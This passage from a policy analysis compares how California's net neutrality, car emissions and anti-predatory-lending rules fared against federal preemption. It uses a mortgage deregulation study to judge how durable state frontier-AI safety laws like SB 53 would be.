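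- **The waivers sent to Congress in 2026:** In June the EPA relabeled four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024, and it added another two in July. On September 2 Howell ordered the agency to undo the June step. The administration appealed on September 15, as Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, reported.
- **The fuel-economy suit:** In a separate case filed on March 12, the United States (2026) argues that the federal fuel-economy statute overrides California's carbon dioxide limits and electric-car mandates.

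Howell noted that, according to their own text, the waivers were not rules. She wrote that the EPA was asking her to believe both that it had reclassified them and that it had not, which she called "Orwellian doublethink". On November 4 senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). Democratic majorities in January make another attempt unlikely for now.

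A state rule that needs federal consent is a weak hedge against federal reversal because the federal government can withdraw its consent. California's car rules resemble Law B in the earlier example, which was dependable only while federal safeguards lasted. Five decades of federal waivers made the car rules look dependable, but the state lost some of those waivers in 2019 and 2025, when the federal government was also loosening its own standards.

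A requirement for federal consent also changes which side has to win in court. Internet providers needed a court order to stop SB 822, whereas California needs one to restore its 2025 car and truck rules, which automakers can ignore in the meantime. The states that copied California gained little extra security because their standards depend on the same waivers, so one vote in Congress blocked the rules in all of them.

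### Mortgage lending

A 1994 federal law restricted the most expensive home loans, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) describes how Congress then failed to act against predatory lending, states and cities passed their own laws, and lenders organized to attack those laws.

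North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999. Many such laws restricted prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and can trap them in a bad one. The laws seem to have worked. Ding and Quercia compared 1.2 million loans and linked the laws to a 13 percent reduction in prepayment penalties.

On January 7, 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them from most state laws on credit terms and issued its own standard against predatory lending. The OCC (2004) said the exemption would help the banks plan and operate efficiently. The agency relied on earlier court decisions and existing federal regulation of banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries*. Unlike the FCC after it reclassified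 broadband, the OCC had real regulatory power over the banks it exempted.

State banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, which gave economists a natural experiment. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied about 7 million loans, 3.6 million of them in states with laws against predatory lending. They compared loans made in the two years before the exemption with loans made in the two years after it. Their basic measure is a difference between two changes:

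Effect = (N after − N before) − (O after − O before)

N is the outcome for national banks, such as the share of loans with a prepayment penalty, and O is the same outcome for other lenders. Suppose that share rose from 20 to 35 percent at national banks and from 30 to 35 percent at other lenders. The effect would be 15 − 5, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the other lenders' change removes whatever affected the whole market, such as rising house prices. The economists also compared lenders within the same county and month so that local demand for credit would not distort the result. As a further check, they subtracted the same difference for states without such laws, where the exemption should have had no effect.

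They found that after the exemption:

- National banks were 14 to 15 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where about 30 percent of loans had one.
- The period in which the penalty applied grew by four months, against an average of eight.
- National banks' borrowers had credit scores about 41 points lower, and they borrowed more against the value of their homes.

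Lenders that still had to obey state law also shifted toward riskier loans in counties where national banks had a large share of the market. They became 7 percent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 percent more likely to make interest-only loans or loans that put off repaying the principal, features that state law did not directly restrict. Their loans also became 3.5 percent more likely to default. The shift toward riskier loans did not occur where national banks had a small share, which suggests that competition caused it.

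These figures come from a draft, but the published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), reports the same pattern for prepayment penalties and for competing lenders. The draft attributes only about 10 percent of the rise in predatory features, particularly prepayment penalties, to the exemption's direct effect on national banks. The data omitted fees and the size of the penalties, so the study could not measure everything that made a loan abusive.

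The harm took time to appear. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) found that the exemption raised annual lending by 11 percent in 2004–2006 and reduced missed payments during the boom, but increased them in the bust. Anyone judging the exemption in 2005 could reasonably have called it a success. Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state consumer laws in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the housing market had crashed.

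### What decided each result

| | Federal law at the time | Did the state need consent? | Could companies treat states differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | Absent, because the FCC had given up its power | No | Largely, customer by customer | State law survived |
| Car emissions | Bars state limits unless the EPA waives the ban | Yes | Partly, by building cars to two standards | Some rules lost in 2019, restored in 2022, others lost in 2025 |
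| Mortgage lending | Contrary, for national banks only | No | Yes, loan by loan | State laws lost their hold on national banks |
| Frontier AI | Mostly absent | No | For reports and staff protections, but hardly for a published framework | No court ruling yet |

Federal law explains most of why SB 822 and the mortgage laws fared differently. Federal officials opposed the state rules in both cases, but only the OCC had statutory authority to override them. North Carolina's law would not have survived a valid federal regulation, however popular or carefully drafted it was.

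Companies' ability to treat states differently affected how far the protection spread more than whether it survived. A lender could offer one loan in North Carolina and a riskier one in a state without such a law, so each state protected only its own borrowers. SB 822 likewise covers only Californians, though it may have influence elsewhere. That limit made the law easier to defend as a rule about local service. SB 53 reaches further, which makes it a better national hedge but also more open to challenge.

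### The same three conditions in frontier AI

The frontier laws most resemble SB 822, California's net neutrality law, because an administration ended a federal duty, no agency has general power to regulate frontier models, and the states don't need federal permission to act. Trump's December 2025 order has much the same aim as the FCC's ban on state net neutrality rules. If the Justice Department argued that a federal policy of light regulation overrides SB 53, it would have to explain to courts in California why *ACA Connects* does not apply.

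A federal safety law could weaken that defense. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without its ban on state laws and said nothing else about them. If a later administration decided that no rules were needed, developers could cite *Ray*, since the Commerce Department would have chosen not to use its power to regulate. The more power Congress gives a federal agency over AI, the more important it is for the statute to preserve state law even when the agency does nothing.

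Congress could also recreate the problem California had with its car emissions waivers by letting states exceed a federal minimum only with Commerce's approval. Congress cannot now use the Congressional Review Act against SB 53, because the Act covers federal agency rules and SB 53 is a state statute. But an approval from Commerce would be a federal action, and a hostile administration might relabel it as a rule, as the EPA did with the waivers. Congress could then overturn the approval with a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes that an ordinary preemption bill needs.

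The mortgage study points to a risk in partial exemptions. If California required a month of independent testing before a release, and the federal government excused developers that had signed voluntary testing agreements with it, those developers could release new models a month earlier. Their competitors would still have to complete the state's tests, but might make up time by shortening internal reviews that no law required. An exemption from today's disclosure duties would give a developer little advantage, but the risk would grow if states added stronger rules.

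The comparison with SB 822 makes the frontier laws look more protective than they are. California could copy a complete federal rulebook and restore nearly everything its residents had lost. The frontier laws replace much less of the federal safeguards, so even one that survived as easily as SB 822 would protect people much less.

States also had more leverage over the older industries. An internet provider has cables in the state, a carmaker sells through local dealers, and a mortgage is secured on a house in the state. A foreign developer can release a model's weights to Californians without any such ties. The three older disputes were also about federal power over an industry, but courts could strike down AI disclosure duties on free speech grounds even if Congress wanted to keep them.

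The effects of state AI laws will be harder to measure. Di Maggio and colleagues had data on millions of loans and thousands of defaults, and could compare lenders subject to the rule with lenders exempt from it. SB 53 covers only a handful of large developers, and it aims to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. If Congress displaced the frontier laws, years could pass without a disaster whether or not the laws had been reducing the risk.
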